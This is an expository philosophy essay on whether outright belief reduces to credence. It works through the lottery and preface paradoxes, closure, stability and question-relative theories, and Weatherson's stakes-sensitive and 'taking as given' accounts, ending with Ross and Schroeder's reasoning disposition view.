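1. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. By sufficiency, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket.
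2. By closure, it is rational to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
3. But it is certain that one of them will win, so the probability that they will all lose is 0.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same paradox. A threshold of 1 avoids the paradox but rules out almost everything that people ordinarily count as belief. Anyone who wants to keep closure will therefore reject the argument's first step, that a credence of 0.999 makes it rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. Many philosophers find that rejection plausible even for a single ticket, because the evidence is purely statistical.

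David Makinson's preface paradox is an argument against necessity, the claim that rational belief requires a credence above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and a historian's short book makes twelve independent claims, each researched well enough to deserve a credence of 0.9. It seems plainly rational for her to believe each claim. By closure, it is then rational for her to believe that all twelve are true. But her credence that all twelve are true should be 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 0.28. She would rationally believe something she should consider probably false, so rational belief would not require a high credence.

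In the traditional version, the author also writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. Our historian should not believe this of her own book, because the probability of at least one error is about 0.72, which is below her threshold. If the book had nineteen such claims, the probability would be about 0.86, which is above it. By the Lockean thesis, she should then believe every claim in the book and also believe that at least one of them is false.

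### Giving up closure under conjunction

Lockeans usually reply that closure is false and that neither paradox shows anything wrong with the threshold. The accuracy argument supports this reply. Take a lottery with only three tickets, and let a true belief score 1 and a false one −1.5, so that the threshold is 0.6. Each ticket has a probability of 2/3 of losing, so a Lockean believes of each that it will lose. These three beliefs cannot all be true, but whichever ticket wins, two will be true and one false, for a total of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Someone who avoids the inconsistency by having no belief about any of the tickets scores 0, so the inconsistent Lockean is more accurate whatever the outcome.

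Suppose a true belief earns one point and a false belief loses 99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has inconsistent beliefs but is guaranteed 999 − 99 = 900 points. Easwaran bases a general account of coherence on comparing such scores. A set of beliefs is coherent, in the strong sense, if no other set is at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in some, and inconsistent sets can meet this condition.

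A Lockean who gives up closure can still hold that logic constrains belief. If one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first, so a Lockean who believes the first should believe the second. As long as a false belief is worse than a true one is good, a Lockean will never believe both a claim and its negation, because one of the two must be false. Small sets of inconsistent beliefs are also irrational. If several claims cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so at a threshold of 0.99 an inconsistent set must contain more than a hundred beliefs. A Lockean can therefore explain why it is such a good objection to show that three or four of someone's firm beliefs contradict each other.

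Closure can fail much sooner than consistency. At the historian's threshold of 0.85, it fails for just two claims, since her credence in any two of them together is 0.81. If she believes that a bridge opened in 1820, and believes that its engineer was Scottish, she should still not believe that the bridge opened in 1820 and its engineer was Scottish. This is strange if she has just written both sentences one after the other. It also conflicts with ordinary argument, in which people accept several premises separately and expect to be held to what follows from them together. The Lockean can reply that the risk of error does grow as premises are added, and that a careful arguer keeps track of it. But then the arguer seems to be working with credences, and it is hard to see what the beliefs contribute.

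On the Lockean view, confirming one belief can also require giving up another, a problem Hannes Leitgeb took up in *The Review Paradox*. Suppose the Lockean in the three-ticket lottery learns that ticket 1 has lost, as they already believed. The probability that ticket 2 will lose falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so they should stop believing it will lose. Goodman and Salow (2023) report in *Belief Revision from Probability* that at thresholds below about 0.62, learning something they already believed can even lead a Lockean to switch from believing another claim to believing its negation.

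Giving up the belief that ticket 2 will lose is easier to defend than it sounds, because the news about ticket 1 makes ticket 2 more likely to win, and a person who ignored this would be making a mistake. But the case does show that a Lockean cannot always add a new discovery to their existing beliefs without losing some of them.

### When a threshold and closure agree

Closure and the Lockean thesis do not always conflict. Suppose someone waiting for a parcel has a credence of 0.6 that a neighbour took it in, 0.3 that it is at the depot, and 0.1 that a thief has it.

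- At a threshold of 0.6, the person believes that a neighbour has the parcel, along with everything that follows from this. Their beliefs are closed.
- At a threshold of 0.7, they believe that a neighbour or the depot has it (0.9) and that a neighbour or a thief has it (0.7). Together these claims entail that a neighbour has it, but the credence in that is only 0.6. Closure fails.
- At a threshold of 0.9, they believe only that a neighbour or the depot has it, and what follows from that. Their beliefs are closed again.

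In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) prove a general test for when a Lockean's beliefs are closed under deduction, given a finite number of possibilities, each with some probability, and a threshold above one half. The beliefs are closed exactly when there is a set of possibilities such that the Lockean believes just what is true in all of them, and each possibility in the set is more probable than all the possibilities outside the set combined. Suppose the possibilities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, the set contains only the first possibility, whose probability of 0.6 exceeds the remaining 0.4. At 0.9, the set contains the first two, and the less likely of them has a probability of 0.3, which exceeds the remaining 0.1. At 0.7, no set both passes the test and matches the person's beliefs,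 so those beliefs are not closed.

The test is hard to pass when many possibilities are open. If a person leaves n possibilities open, each must be more probable than all the possibilities they rule out combined. So the probability of what they rule out must be below 1/(n + 1), and the probability of what they believe must be above n/(n + 1). Someone who leaves nine possibilities open needs a credence above 0.9 that one of the nine is correct, and someone who leaves ninety-nine open needs a credence above 0.99. In a fair lottery every ticket has the same chance of winning, so a person cannot rule out even one ticket and pass the test. Their beliefs can be closed only if the threshold is so high that they believe nothing except that some ticket will win.

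Leitgeb's stability theory leads to the same condition, starting from the idea that a rational belief should survive the discovery of anything compatible with it. With the threshold at one half, a set of possibilities is stable if its probability stays above one half whenever the person learns something that does not exclude the whole set.

In the parcel case, the set containing only "a neighbour has it" is stable because its probability, 0.6, exceeds the 0.4 outside it. Learning that no thief was involved would raise its probability to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and learning that the depot is empty would raise it to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The set "a neighbour or a thief has it" has a higher initial probability, 0.7, but is not stable. If the neighbours all truthfully said they had not seen the parcel, its probability would fall to 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25.

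The most damaging evidence against a set leaves only its least probable member and everything outside the set. A set is therefore stable exactly when each member is more probable than everything outside the set combined, which is the test Flaminio and colleagues give for closure. Leitgeb can keep both closure and the Lockean thesis by letting the threshold depend on the person's credences. In the parcel case, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 are acceptable, but 0.7 is not.

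The difficulty is that what a person can believe depends on how finely they divide up the possibilities. Suppose they have two neighbours, one on each side, who are equally likely to have taken the parcel in. The 0.6 probability that a neighbour has it now splits into two possibilities at 0.3 each. Neither is more probable than the remaining 0.4, so the set containing both is no longer stable. If the neighbour on the left turned out not to have the parcel, the probability that a neighbour had it would be 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. So a person who starts to wonder *which* neighbour has the parcel can no longer believe that a neighbour has it, though their credence in this is still 0.6. They can still believe that no thief has it, since each of the other three possibilities has a probability of 0.3, which is greater than the thief's 0.1.

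Even irrelevant distinctions have this effect. If the person tosses a fair coin and divides each of the three original possibilities according to how it lands, "a neighbour has it" again splits into two possibilities with probability 0.3 each, and the person no longer believes it. After a second toss divides the possibilities further, only the set containing every possibility is stable, so the person can't believe anything about where the parcel is.

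Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Part of the case, which Douven and Rott later built on, was a calculation of how likely a randomly chosen probability distribution is to yield an informative set of beliefs under different theories. This was much more likely under a similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly than under Leitgeb's.

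A simple example illustrates the scepticism. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that this takes no more than seven tosses is 127/128, or over 0.99. But the probability that it takes exactly seven is 1/128, the same as the probability that it takes more than seven, so the seven-toss possibility does not outweigh all the longer ones together. The same holds for any number of tosses. So with the threshold at one half, a person who divides the possibilities by the number of tosses cannot rationally believe that the coin will land heads within a thousand tosses.

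### Belief relative to a question

Goodman and Salow reject stability but keep closure. They hold that a person's beliefs are always relative to a question, which they represent as a list of answers, exactly one of which is true.

1. Find the probability of each answer, given the person's evidence.
2. For each answer, add up the probabilities of all the answers that are *more* probable than it.
3. If the total is below the threshold, the answer stays open. If the total reaches the threshold, the person rules the answer out.

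The person believes whatever follows from their evidence together with the claim that one of the open answers is correct. Their beliefs are therefore closed under logical consequence, and everything they believe is highly probable. The rule preserves the part of the Lockean thesis that says high probability is necessary for belief, but gives up the part that says it is sufficient, since a claim can be highly probable without following from the evidence and the open answers.

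Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and the threshold is 0.95. If the question is which ticket will win, each of the 100 answers has a probability of 0.01. No answer is more probable than any other, so the total for each is 0 and they all stay open. The person therefore doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. If the question is instead whether ticket 1 will win, "no" has a probability of 0.99 and "yes" has a probability of 0.01. The total for "no" is 0, so it stays open. The total for "yes" is 0.99, which is above the threshold, so the person rules it out and believes that ticket 1 will lose. The results are the same for any threshold above 0 and up to 0.99.

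The rule has a surprising result in the preface case. If the question is which of the historian's twelve claims are true, the most probable single answer is that they all are, at 0.28. The answers on which exactly one claim is false have a combined probability of about 0.38, and those on which exactly two are false add about 0.23. The total is about 0.89, which is above her threshold of 0.85, so she can rule out three or more errors and believes that the book contains at most two. But she does not believe any particular claim, because she has not ruled out every answer on which it is false. She believes a claim only when the question is narrowed to that claim alone. The rule keeps her from holding a belief with a credence of 0.28, but she also loses her beliefs about bridges and engineers whenever she considers the book as a whole.

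In other cases, the rule is more permissive than stability. In the coin-tossing case, with a threshold of 0.99, the person believes that heads will come up within seven tosses. If the first toss lands tails, they believe that heads will come up within the next seven, but no longer that it will come up by the seventh toss overall. Leitgeb's guiding idea would forbid giving up that belief, because a first toss of tails was compatible with everything they believed. Goodman and Salow think the person is right to give it up, and this is hard to dispute, since someone who has seen six tails in a row should not be sure that the seventh toss will land heads.

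Because this account sets a threshold on total probability, it avoids an objection that Goodman and Salow raise against Lin and Kelly's theory, which compares answers one at a time and rules out any answer that is much less probable than some other. Suppose a deck is 90 per cent likely to be an ordinary pack and 10 per cent likely to be a trick pack of 52 aces of spades. If the question is whether the pack is fair and which card the person will draw, the trick pack is a single answer with probability 0.1, while the fair pack splits into 52 answers of about 0.017 each. The trick pack is nearly six times as probable as any other answer. If that ratio is enough to rule the others out, the person believes that the pack is a trick one, despite having a credence of only 0.1 that it is. Under Goodman and Salow's rule, with a threshold of 0.85, all 53 answers stay open.

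### Defect or fact about belief

Both stability and the question-relative rule make belief depend on a partition, the way someone divides up the possibilities. A person can therefore lose a belief by dividing the possibilities more finely, even if their evidence and credences stay the same. The risk-management view has a similar oddity, because whether Sarah believed what Hannah had told her seemed to depend on which guest she was serving.

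Goodman and Salow accept this dependence on the question because they think that when people say what someone believes, they usually have in mind the question under discussion. In one of their examples, a person is about to toss a fair coin 100 times. If the question is whether it will land heads more than 90 times, it is true to say that the person believes it won't. But if the question is what exact sequence will come up, every answer is equally probable, and the rule leaves the person with no belief about the result beyond what their evidence entails. What the rule implies about lotteries also matches what many people would say. "Your ticket won't win" is a natural reply to a friend planning how to spend the prize, while "I have no idea" is a natural reply to someone who asks which ticket will win.

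This defence works less well for the stability theory. Wondering which neighbour has a parcel is at least a way of thinking harder about where it is, but a coin toss has nothing to do with the parcel, so nobody should lose a belief about the parcel because of one. The question-relative rule avoids this problem when the coin is fair. The toss halves the probability of every answer and doubles the number of answers, so the totals that decide which answers stay open do not change. With the threshold at one half, the person still believes that a neighbour has the parcel. They do lose that belief, as under stability, if they ask which neighbour has it.

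It also matters who sets the question. If the speaker describing Holly sets it, one speaker could say she believes her ticket will lose, another speaker in a different conversation could deny it, and both could be right. That may be true of the *word* "believes", but it fits badly with explanations of what Holly does. If she throws her ticket away because she believes it will lose, her reason cannot depend on what other people are discussing. The explanation works better if the question is the one Holly was considering when she threw the ticket away. Belief's dependence on questions is then a fact about her psychology, and a reductionist must include the question, as well as her credences, among the facts on which belief supervenes.

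Even then, closure holds only within a single question. If someone asked Holly about each of the 100 tickets in turn, she would believe each time that the ticket would lose. A Lockean holds all 100 beliefs at once and refuses to combine them. On the question-relative rule, Holly cannot combine them either, because she would have to consider which ticket will win, and relative to that question she has none of the 100 beliefs. The rule preserves closure only if a person's beliefs are answers to the question at hand. If people keep the same beliefs from one question to the next, as they seem to when they make plans, the lottery paradox returns when they combine them.

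## Belief as confidence above a threshold that moves with the stakes

Goodman and Salow let a person's beliefs depend on the question they are considering. On the risk-management view, the confidence required for belief depends instead on the stakes. Ross and Schroeder call this view pragmatic credal reductivism.

Defenders put the threshold roughly where a person becomes confident enough to act as if the claim were true, that is, to do whatever would be best if it were true. A customer who sets off for the bank without checking its hours is acting as if it is open. The view has three main versions, which describe this connection between belief and action differently.

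### Three versions of the view

Ganson (2008), in *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief*, states that a person believes a claim outright in some circumstances only if they are confident enough to be willing to act as if it is true in those circumstances. Ross and Schroeder read this requirement as part of a full account of belief. On that account, a believer is willing to act as if the claim is true in all or most circumstances, and does not count as believing it in those where they are unwilling.

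According to Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, a person believes a claim if their credence in it is high enough for the claim itself to be the reason they act on, for every relevant act. A customer who believes that the bank is open can set off because it is open, not just because it is probably open.

Weatherson's *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (2005) gives the most precise version. It starts from the idea that to believe a claim is to treat it as true in practical reasoning. If a person already treats a claim as true, supposing it is true should not change their preferences. So a person believes a claim if and only if conditionalizing on it would change none of their relevant preferences.

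Without the word "relevant", the account would imply that nobody believes statues don't wave. Most people would take a bet that pays eternal life in paradise if a statue waves back at them, through random quantum effects, and costs a penny if it doesn't. They would refuse the same bet on the supposition that the statue will stay still. Weatherson excludes such preferences by counting only options that are live, meaning that the person really could take them, and salient, meaning that the person takes them seriously in deliberation. Many people could gamble thousands of dollars by phone but seldom consider it seriously, so that option is live but not salient. Playing for the Boston Red Sox may be salient to a daydreamer, but it is not live.

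### The test on one decision

Weatherson adapts an example from Fantl and McGrath. Louise and Harry want to travel to the fifth station out of the city, where local trains stop but expresses do not. An unmarked train is about to leave, and another passenger says it is a local, so both are about 0.9 confident that it is. They could instead wait a few minutes for a train that is certainly a local. If they board now and the train is an express, they will have to come back and arrive a little late. Louise would hardly mind, but Harry would miss the start of his daughter's soccer game.

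With invented payoffs, the choice looks like this:

| | Train is a local | Train is an express | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louise boards | 1 | −2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Harry boards | 1 | −20 | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Either of them waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Louise prefers boarding to waiting, and supposing that the train is a local would not change her preference, so she believes that it is a local. Harry prefers to wait, but he would prefer to board if he supposed that the train was a local. He therefore does not believe that it is a local, although he is exactly as confident as Louise. By the formula L / (L + G), her threshold is 2/3 and his is 20/21, or about 0.95.

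The full test also covers preferences conditional on other claims that the person takes seriously. Suppose Louise wonders whether the passenger was only guessing. If she assumes a guess, her confidence that the train is a local falls to 0.6, so boarding is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and she would rather wait. If she also assumes that the train is a local, she would rather board. So while she takes the possibility of a guess seriously, she does not believe that the train is a local, even though boarding is still her best choice. On this version of the test, a person can sensibly act as if a claim is true without believing it.

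The test depends on what the person thinks is at stake. In an example from *Rationality*, Coraline is offered a bet on the date of Agincourt, and an envelope contains the sum she will lose if she is wrong. The sum is a billion dollars, but she is convinced that it is ten dollars, so she accepts the bet. Supposing that she has the date right would not change her preference, so this decision gives no reason to deny that she believes she has it right.

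### What the moving threshold explains

Fantl and McGrath think that Louise is justified in believing that the train is a local, but that Harry is not justified in believing this. This is puzzling if justification depends only on evidence, because Louise and Harry have the same evidence. Weatherson replies that both are justified in being about 0.9 confident, and that this much confidence amounts to belief for Louise but not for Harry. Their interests therefore affect whether that confidence counts as belief, which is a matter for the philosophy of mind, but not how confident they should be.

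The view also supports the knowledge-action principle, that a person knows a claim only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Knowing a claim requires justified belief in it. If believing the claim requires enough credence to act on it, then anyone who knows it is justified in having that much credence, and so can rationally act on it. Stakes can then affect knowledge by changing how much credence belief requires.

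A moving threshold is also less arbitrary than a fixed one, since the person's own potential gains and losses determine it. But these advantages do not show that belief is a kind of credence. Ross and Schroeder also derive the knowledge-action principle from their own non-reductive theory, and argue that the reductive view conflicts with four ordinary principles about belief.

### Whether a confident person was wrong

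Anyone who believes something false is wrong about it. Ross and Schroeder call this principle correctness, and the argument they base on it comes from Fantl and McGrath, who used it against a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.98, and someone has a credence of 0.99 in a claim that turns out to be false. If told they were wrong, they can answer, "I took no stand about whether p is true or false", and point out that they had allowed for a 1 per cent chance that it was false. This defence is just as good when the stakes set the threshold at 0.98.

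Matthew Lee replies that such arguments merely assume that high confidence in a falsehood is not a mistake. A reductionist can add that a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood is at least very inaccurate. The moving threshold even fits the natural thing to say if the train turns out to be an express, which is that Louise, who boarded it, was wrong about it, while Harry, who stayed on the platform, had only thought it was likely to be a local.

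*Rationality* answers Lee with the case of Marie, a scientist who knows that an event has a 0.999 chance of happening. When her assistant asks whether it will happen, she says it probably will, but there is a one in a thousand chance it won't. The event does not happen, and Marie has made no mistake. But if little depends on the event, her credence is above the threshold, so a reductionist must say that she believed it would happen and was wrong.

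This seems a real difficulty. Louise seems wrong because she got on the train without allowing for the possibility that it was an express, whereas Marie allowed for everything that could happen. Their confidence does not explain this difference, since Marie was the more confident of the two.

### Stella and the penny

Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not so confident that she would bet her life on it to win a penny. On the reductive view, if someone offers her that bet, her threshold for belief rises almost to 1, so she stops believing that steel is stronger. Ross and Schroeder find this implausible, because the offer gives her no evidence about steel. They defend a principle of stability, according to which fully rational people do not change a belief purely because their preferences or other credences change in a way that has no bearing on whether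 the belief is true.

A change of taste can have the same effect. Suppose Sarah is choosing a sandwich for herself and is 0.99 confident that the one on the right is almond butter. If it is peanut butter instead, choosing it would be 1 unit worse for her than choosing tuna. She is confident enough to take the sandwich on the right as long as she prefers almond butter to tuna by at least 1/99 of a unit. If her preference becomes weaker than that, she stops believing that the sandwich is almond butter. On the reductive view, losing the belief consists in this change of preference and is not merely caused by it.

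Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, accepts that Stella loses her belief, and argues that the alternative is worse. Suppose she keeps it.

1. Stella believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.
2. She also believes that if it is, taking the bet will win her a penny and cost her nothing.
3. If she puts these together, she believes that taking the bet will win her a penny and cost her nothing.
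4. She would rather have a penny than nothing.
5. Yet she refuses the bet, and is rational to do so.

It is hard to see how a rational person could refuse something she wants and believes she can have without giving anything up. Weatherson would rather abandon stability than this connection between belief, desire and action. He also offers a more ordinary case in which someone seems to lose a belief without new evidence. One parent asks whether a salad has nuts in it, and the other says no. The parent who asked then suggests packing it for their child's lunch. The other now wants to check, because the child's pre-school is strict about nuts.

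Drawing on work by the philosopher Soter, Fogal argues in *Reasons and Belief* that people can keep a belief while stopping it from having its usual effects on their reasoning and action, as they do when they lie or reason hypothetically. Stella could then still believe that steel is stronger without using that belief in her decision. This explains how she could refuse the bet, but not why refusing is rational. The obvious reason is that she isn't certain about steel, so her credence would guide the decision instead of her belief.

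The two cases do not seem to support the reductive view equally well. If someone asked Stella right after she refused the bet whether steel is stronger than Styrofoam, she would surely say yes. The parent, asked again about the nuts, might say "I don't think so, but let me look." A threshold that depends on gains and losses treats the two cases alike, even though the parent has reopened a question and Stella has only turned down a ridiculous offer.

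### Claims that make no practical difference

Most claims are irrelevant to any decision a person has to make. Ross and Schroeder's example is the claim that when Salvador Dalí painted *The Persistence of Memory*, his moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. Almost nobody's preferences would change on supposing this true, or on supposing it false. So on the simplest version of the reductive view, almost everyone believes both the claim and its negation.

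A reductionist could avoid this by counting every choice a person might conceivably face. But then Louise would have to be confident enough for Harry's choice too, and the view would no longer explain why she believes something he does not.

Weatherson noticed the problem in 2005, using the example of whether Julius Caesar had breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon, and responded by requiring that belief also involve a credence above one half. Ross and Schroeder reply with the case of Flip, who knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads. Nothing Flip cares about depends on whether the next such penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads, and his credence that it will is above one half, so Weatherson's account implies that he believes it will. But surely he could suspend judgment instead. His belief would also violate the principle of sufficient evidence,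 that it is rational to believe a claim only if the evidence significantly favours it over its negation.

The simplest repair is to raise the minimum threshold to, say, 0.95, however low the stakes. Flip would then have no belief about the penny, but Louise would also have none about the train. The new minimum would also need its own justification, as any fixed threshold does. A better reply is that Flip would never ignore the possibility of tails when making a decision, and so does not believe that the penny will land heads. Weatherson later gave this reply, but it depends on how Flip reasons and not only on his credences and preferences.

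### Three claims about Dalí's moustache

The minimum of one half also permits small sets of contradictory beliefs. Ross and Schroeder ask what Gala, Dalí's wife, should believe about these claims:

- The number of hairs in the left half of the moustache is not divisible by 3.
- The number of hairs in the right half is not divisible by 3.
- The number of hairs in at least one half is divisible by 3.

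If the first two are true, the third is false. Suppose Gala has no idea how many hairs there are. For each half, she gives equal probability to remainders of 0, 1 and 2 when the number is divided by 3, and she treats the two halves as independent. Her credence in each of the first two claims is 2/3. The probability that both are true is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so her credence in the third is 5/9. All three credences are above one half, so if none of the claims matters to her, she believes all of them. This violates the principle that a rational person does not hold a small set of closely related beliefs that cannot all be true. A fixed threshold of 2/3 or more does better here, since it would prevent her from believing all three.

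The theory has a good reply for the case where Gala considers the three claims together. Weatherson treats believing a claim as if it were an option. A person prefers this option when their credence in the claim is above one half and the claim passes the test for their practical choices. They believe a claim only if supposing it true would not change their preferences about believing the others. If Gala supposes that the first claim is true, the third is true only if the number of hairs in the right half is divisible by 3, which has a probability of 1/3. Her credence in the third claim falls from 5/9 to 1/3, and she no longer prefers to believe it. So she does not believe the first claim, and the same reasoning applies to the second. If she supposes that the third is true, her credence in the first falls from 2/3 to (2/9) / (5/9) = 2/5, so she does not believe the third either.

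Weatherson proves more generally that if a person with coherent credences is considering two claims and their conjunction, and believes each claim, they also believe the conjunction. This restores closure where people most expect it, when they are considering the steps of an argument.

Gala still has the contradictory beliefs when she is not thinking about them. Weatherson compares sorting out one's beliefs to cleaning the bathroom, a job that needs doing but can often wait. The comparison suits people who have picked up conflicting beliefs over many years. It is less convincing for Gala, who may never have wondered about the hairs, and whose supposed beliefs disappear as soon as she thinks about them.

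### Taking a claim as given

Flip and Gala count as believers under the 2005 theory, although neither would ever ignore the possibility of being wrong. Weatherson ruled out such cases in 2016 by adding a condition about how people set up decisions. A decision table has columns only for the possibilities a person considers. A person believes a claim only if there is some possible decision for which they would use a table with no column for the claim being false. This condition depends on whether the table includes that column, not on whether the claim has a probability of 0.97 or 0.98.

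Weatherson's *Belief* (2024) makes this the centre of the theory. Sully, a baseball fan, can take one of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year. The second pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that the second bet pays more if they win again and that neither pays if they don't, and he takes the second. His friend Mack wonders whether they won in 2004 or 2005 and decides that it was very probably 2004. He also takes the second bet, but only Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004.

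The new theory has two conditions for believing a claim. First, the person must be willing to take the claim as given in some possible decision. Second, being told to assume the claim must not change their answer to any question they are currently interested in, or their reasons for that answer, except that the claim itself may be one of the reasons.

Erwin meets this condition when he works out how many full centuries have passed since Agincourt. He answers six, and would answer six if told to assume that the battle was in 1415. But he would refuse to bet the welfare of all humanity on that date, although he would accept the bet if told to assume that the date was right. So while he considers the bet, he does not believe that the battle was in 1415.

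The new theory also corrects a mistake about close choices. David is choosing between two cans of chickpeas, each with a 0.999 probability of being in date. If a good can is worth 1 to him and an expired one 0, each choice has an expected utility of 0.999. Supposing that the left can is in date raises its value to 1, so David would prefer it to the right can. By the 2005 test, he therefore does not believe that the left can is in date, and the same reasoning applies to the right can. That is absurd for an ordinary shopper. Weatherson now distinguishes asking which can to take from asking which has the higher expected utility. Only someone who asks the second question has to stop taking it for granted that the cans are in date.

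Stakes matter less in this theory. Someone who stubbornly takes the same things as given whatever the risk still believes them, though he should not. Weatherson concludes that people's interests always bear on what it is rational for them to believe, but affect what they actually believe only if they respond to those interests in the normal way. He also holds that, when they do, a change in interests is itself a change in belief and not just a cause of one, but he is less confident of this than of most of the book's claims.

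### Which objections remain

On this account, correctness is no longer a problem. If the Red Sox had lost in 2004, Sully would have been wrong, because he reasoned as if a loss were impossible. Marie allowed for the unlikely outcome, so she did not believe that the event would happen and was not wrong when it didn't. Flip and Gala no longer count as believers either. Weatherson makes the same point with a die. Nobody would ignore the possibility of a 5 or a 6, so nobody believes that the next roll will be 4 or lower just because the probability is 2/3.

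Under the new theory, Stella still loses her belief about steel while she considers the bet. Weatherson again argues that this is less implausible than allowing her to believe a penny is free and still refuse it. The theory therefore avoids three of the four objections, and Weatherson accepts the implication behind the fourth.

It also leaves no role for a threshold. *Rationality* argues that even a credence of 1 is not always enough for belief, using an example based on one of Williamson's. Someone will toss a fair coin until it has landed heads twice, speeding up so that even infinitely many tosses would take a finite time. The probability of heads at some point is 1, and so is the probability of heads after the first toss. But a bet on heads at some point can never do worse than a bet on heads after the first toss, and it does better if only the first toss lands heads, so Weatherson thinks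 a rational person should prefer it. Anyone who took it as given that the coin will land heads after the first toss would be indifferent between the bets, so the rational person does not believe that it will. A strict defender of expected utility can reply that indifference is rational, because the two bets have the same expected utility.

Ganson has also given up the idea that belief is credence above a threshold. Ganson's *Great Expectations* describes a detective, Sherlock, who knows that one of the 10,000 people on a ship committed a murder. The 10,000 are a chef, a plumber called Joe and 9,998 lawyers. Sherlock is 0.9999 confident that the chef is innocent, but he cannot simply conclude this, because the same reasoning would clear everyone. He then finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a place that plumbers can reach easily, the chef with great difficulty and the lawyers hardly at all.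 He becomes 0.999 confident that Joe did it and 0.0009 confident that the chef did. Sherlock now believes that the chef is innocent and sends him home, although his confidence in this has fallen from 0.9999 to 0.9991.

A moving threshold does not obviously help, since releasing a guilty chef would be just as bad as before. A reductionist could insist that Sherlock already believed each suspect was innocent, as a Lockean says about lottery tickets. Ganson instead keeps a threshold as only one part of belief, which also involves many dispositions to reason, speak, imagine and feel. In an example from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters.

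Weatherson regretted in 2016 that the revised theory was no longer clearly reductive, and says in 2024 that the two conditions are not an analysis or reduction of belief. Sully and Mack illustrate why, since they could have the same credence that the Red Sox won in 2004 and the same preferences about money, but only Sully takes the result as given. Belief would then not supervene on credences and preferences. A reductionist could add people's habits of reasoning to the facts on which belief supervenes, but a willingness to take a claim as given is already close to what philosophers mean by outright belief.

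## What outright belief does in reasoning

Nobody could finish a decision table with a column for every possibility, so anyone who sets one up takes some things as given. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, noticed this about his own theory. A decision table assigns an outcome to each act in each state of the world, but hardly any of these outcomes is certain. Someone who buys a train ticket, for example, may still be mugged on the platform. In a passage that Ross and Schroeder quote, Savage concluded that uncertain outcomes have to "play the role of sure consequences".

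### The same choice, reasoned in two ways

In Ross and Schroeder's example, Renzo must return a DVD to a shop on Canal Street within twenty minutes or pay a $5 fine. The Canal St. Express costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but it has an even chance of skipping Canal Street, which would make him late.

| | Broadway train stops at Canal St. | Broadway train doesn't stop | Expected cost |
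|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Broadway train | $2 | $7 | $4.50 |
| Take the Canal St. Express | $3 | $3 | $3.00 |

Renzo takes the express. In setting out the choice this way, he takes it for granted that the scanner will accept his ticket, although he isn't certain of this. Suppose there is a 0.0001 chance, whichever train he takes, that the scanner will reject the ticket and he will have to buy another. Including this possibility would give his table four columns instead of two, and the expected costs would be:

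- Broadway train: 0.49995 × $2 + 0.49995 × $7 + 0.00005 × $4 + 0.00005 × $9 = $4.5002
- Canal St. Express: 0.9999 × $3 + 0.0001 × $6 = $3.0003

He would still take the express. With either table, he acts as if the scanner will work. With the smaller table, he also reasons as if it will. In Ross and Schroeder's terms, he then *treats the claim as true*, which means he evaluates his options by the procedure he would use if he supposed it was true. With the larger table, he treats the claim as very probable. Weatherson's 2005 test does not distinguish these two cases, because it depends only on whether supposing the claim would change a person's preferences.

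The scanner could not have affected Renzo's choice. Even if it were certain to reject his first ticket, the expected cost would be $6.50 for the Broadway train and $6 for the express. He loses nothing by ignoring the scanner, but he would have to do the calculation to find that out. Many other things could also go wrong, and each independent possibility he adds doubles the number of columns. Adding ten to his first table would give it 2,048 columns, too many to fill in before the shop closes.

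Wedgwood points out in *Outright Belief* that this argument assumes a decision theory that divides the world into states detailed enough to settle how good each act would be. Jeffrey's version allows any division, so Renzo could use just two columns and make each outcome's value an average that already accounts for faulty scanners and muggers. But he would still have to work out those averages.

A person can leave a possibility out of their reasoning without having a belief about it. Wedgwood describes a traveller choosing between the bus and the train from London to Oxford, who considers only whether the traffic will be light or heavy. The bus might crash on the motorway, but the traveller may have no attitude to that possibility. The traveller does treat it as certain that the traffic will be light or heavy and that the bus will arrive accordingly.

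### Belief as a default

People could not decide in every case what to ignore. They would have to reason about whether to treat each claim as true before doing so. If that reasoning also took uncertain claims for granted, they would first have to reason about those claims, and so on without end. If it took nothing uncertain for granted, it would be as unmanageable as the full table.

Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must be automatically disposed to treat some uncertain claims as true. These dispositions must also be defeasible, meaning that something can override them. Otherwise, Sarah would give Algernon the sandwich that might kill him. On their *reasoning disposition account*, believing a claim consists at least partly in having an automatic but defeasible disposition to treat it as true in reasoning.

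If this is right, the risk-management view misdescribes most beliefs. It treats believing as a decision to rely on a claim in light of the stakes, but people have to take claims for granted to make decisions at all. They usually consider the stakes later, when something such as a guest's allergy reminds them how harmful a mistake could be. A defender could reply that people decide on general habits of reliance rather than on each act separately. Sensible reliance would then still reflect how harmful an error would be, but the defender would have to give up the claim that believers weigh that harm on each occasion.

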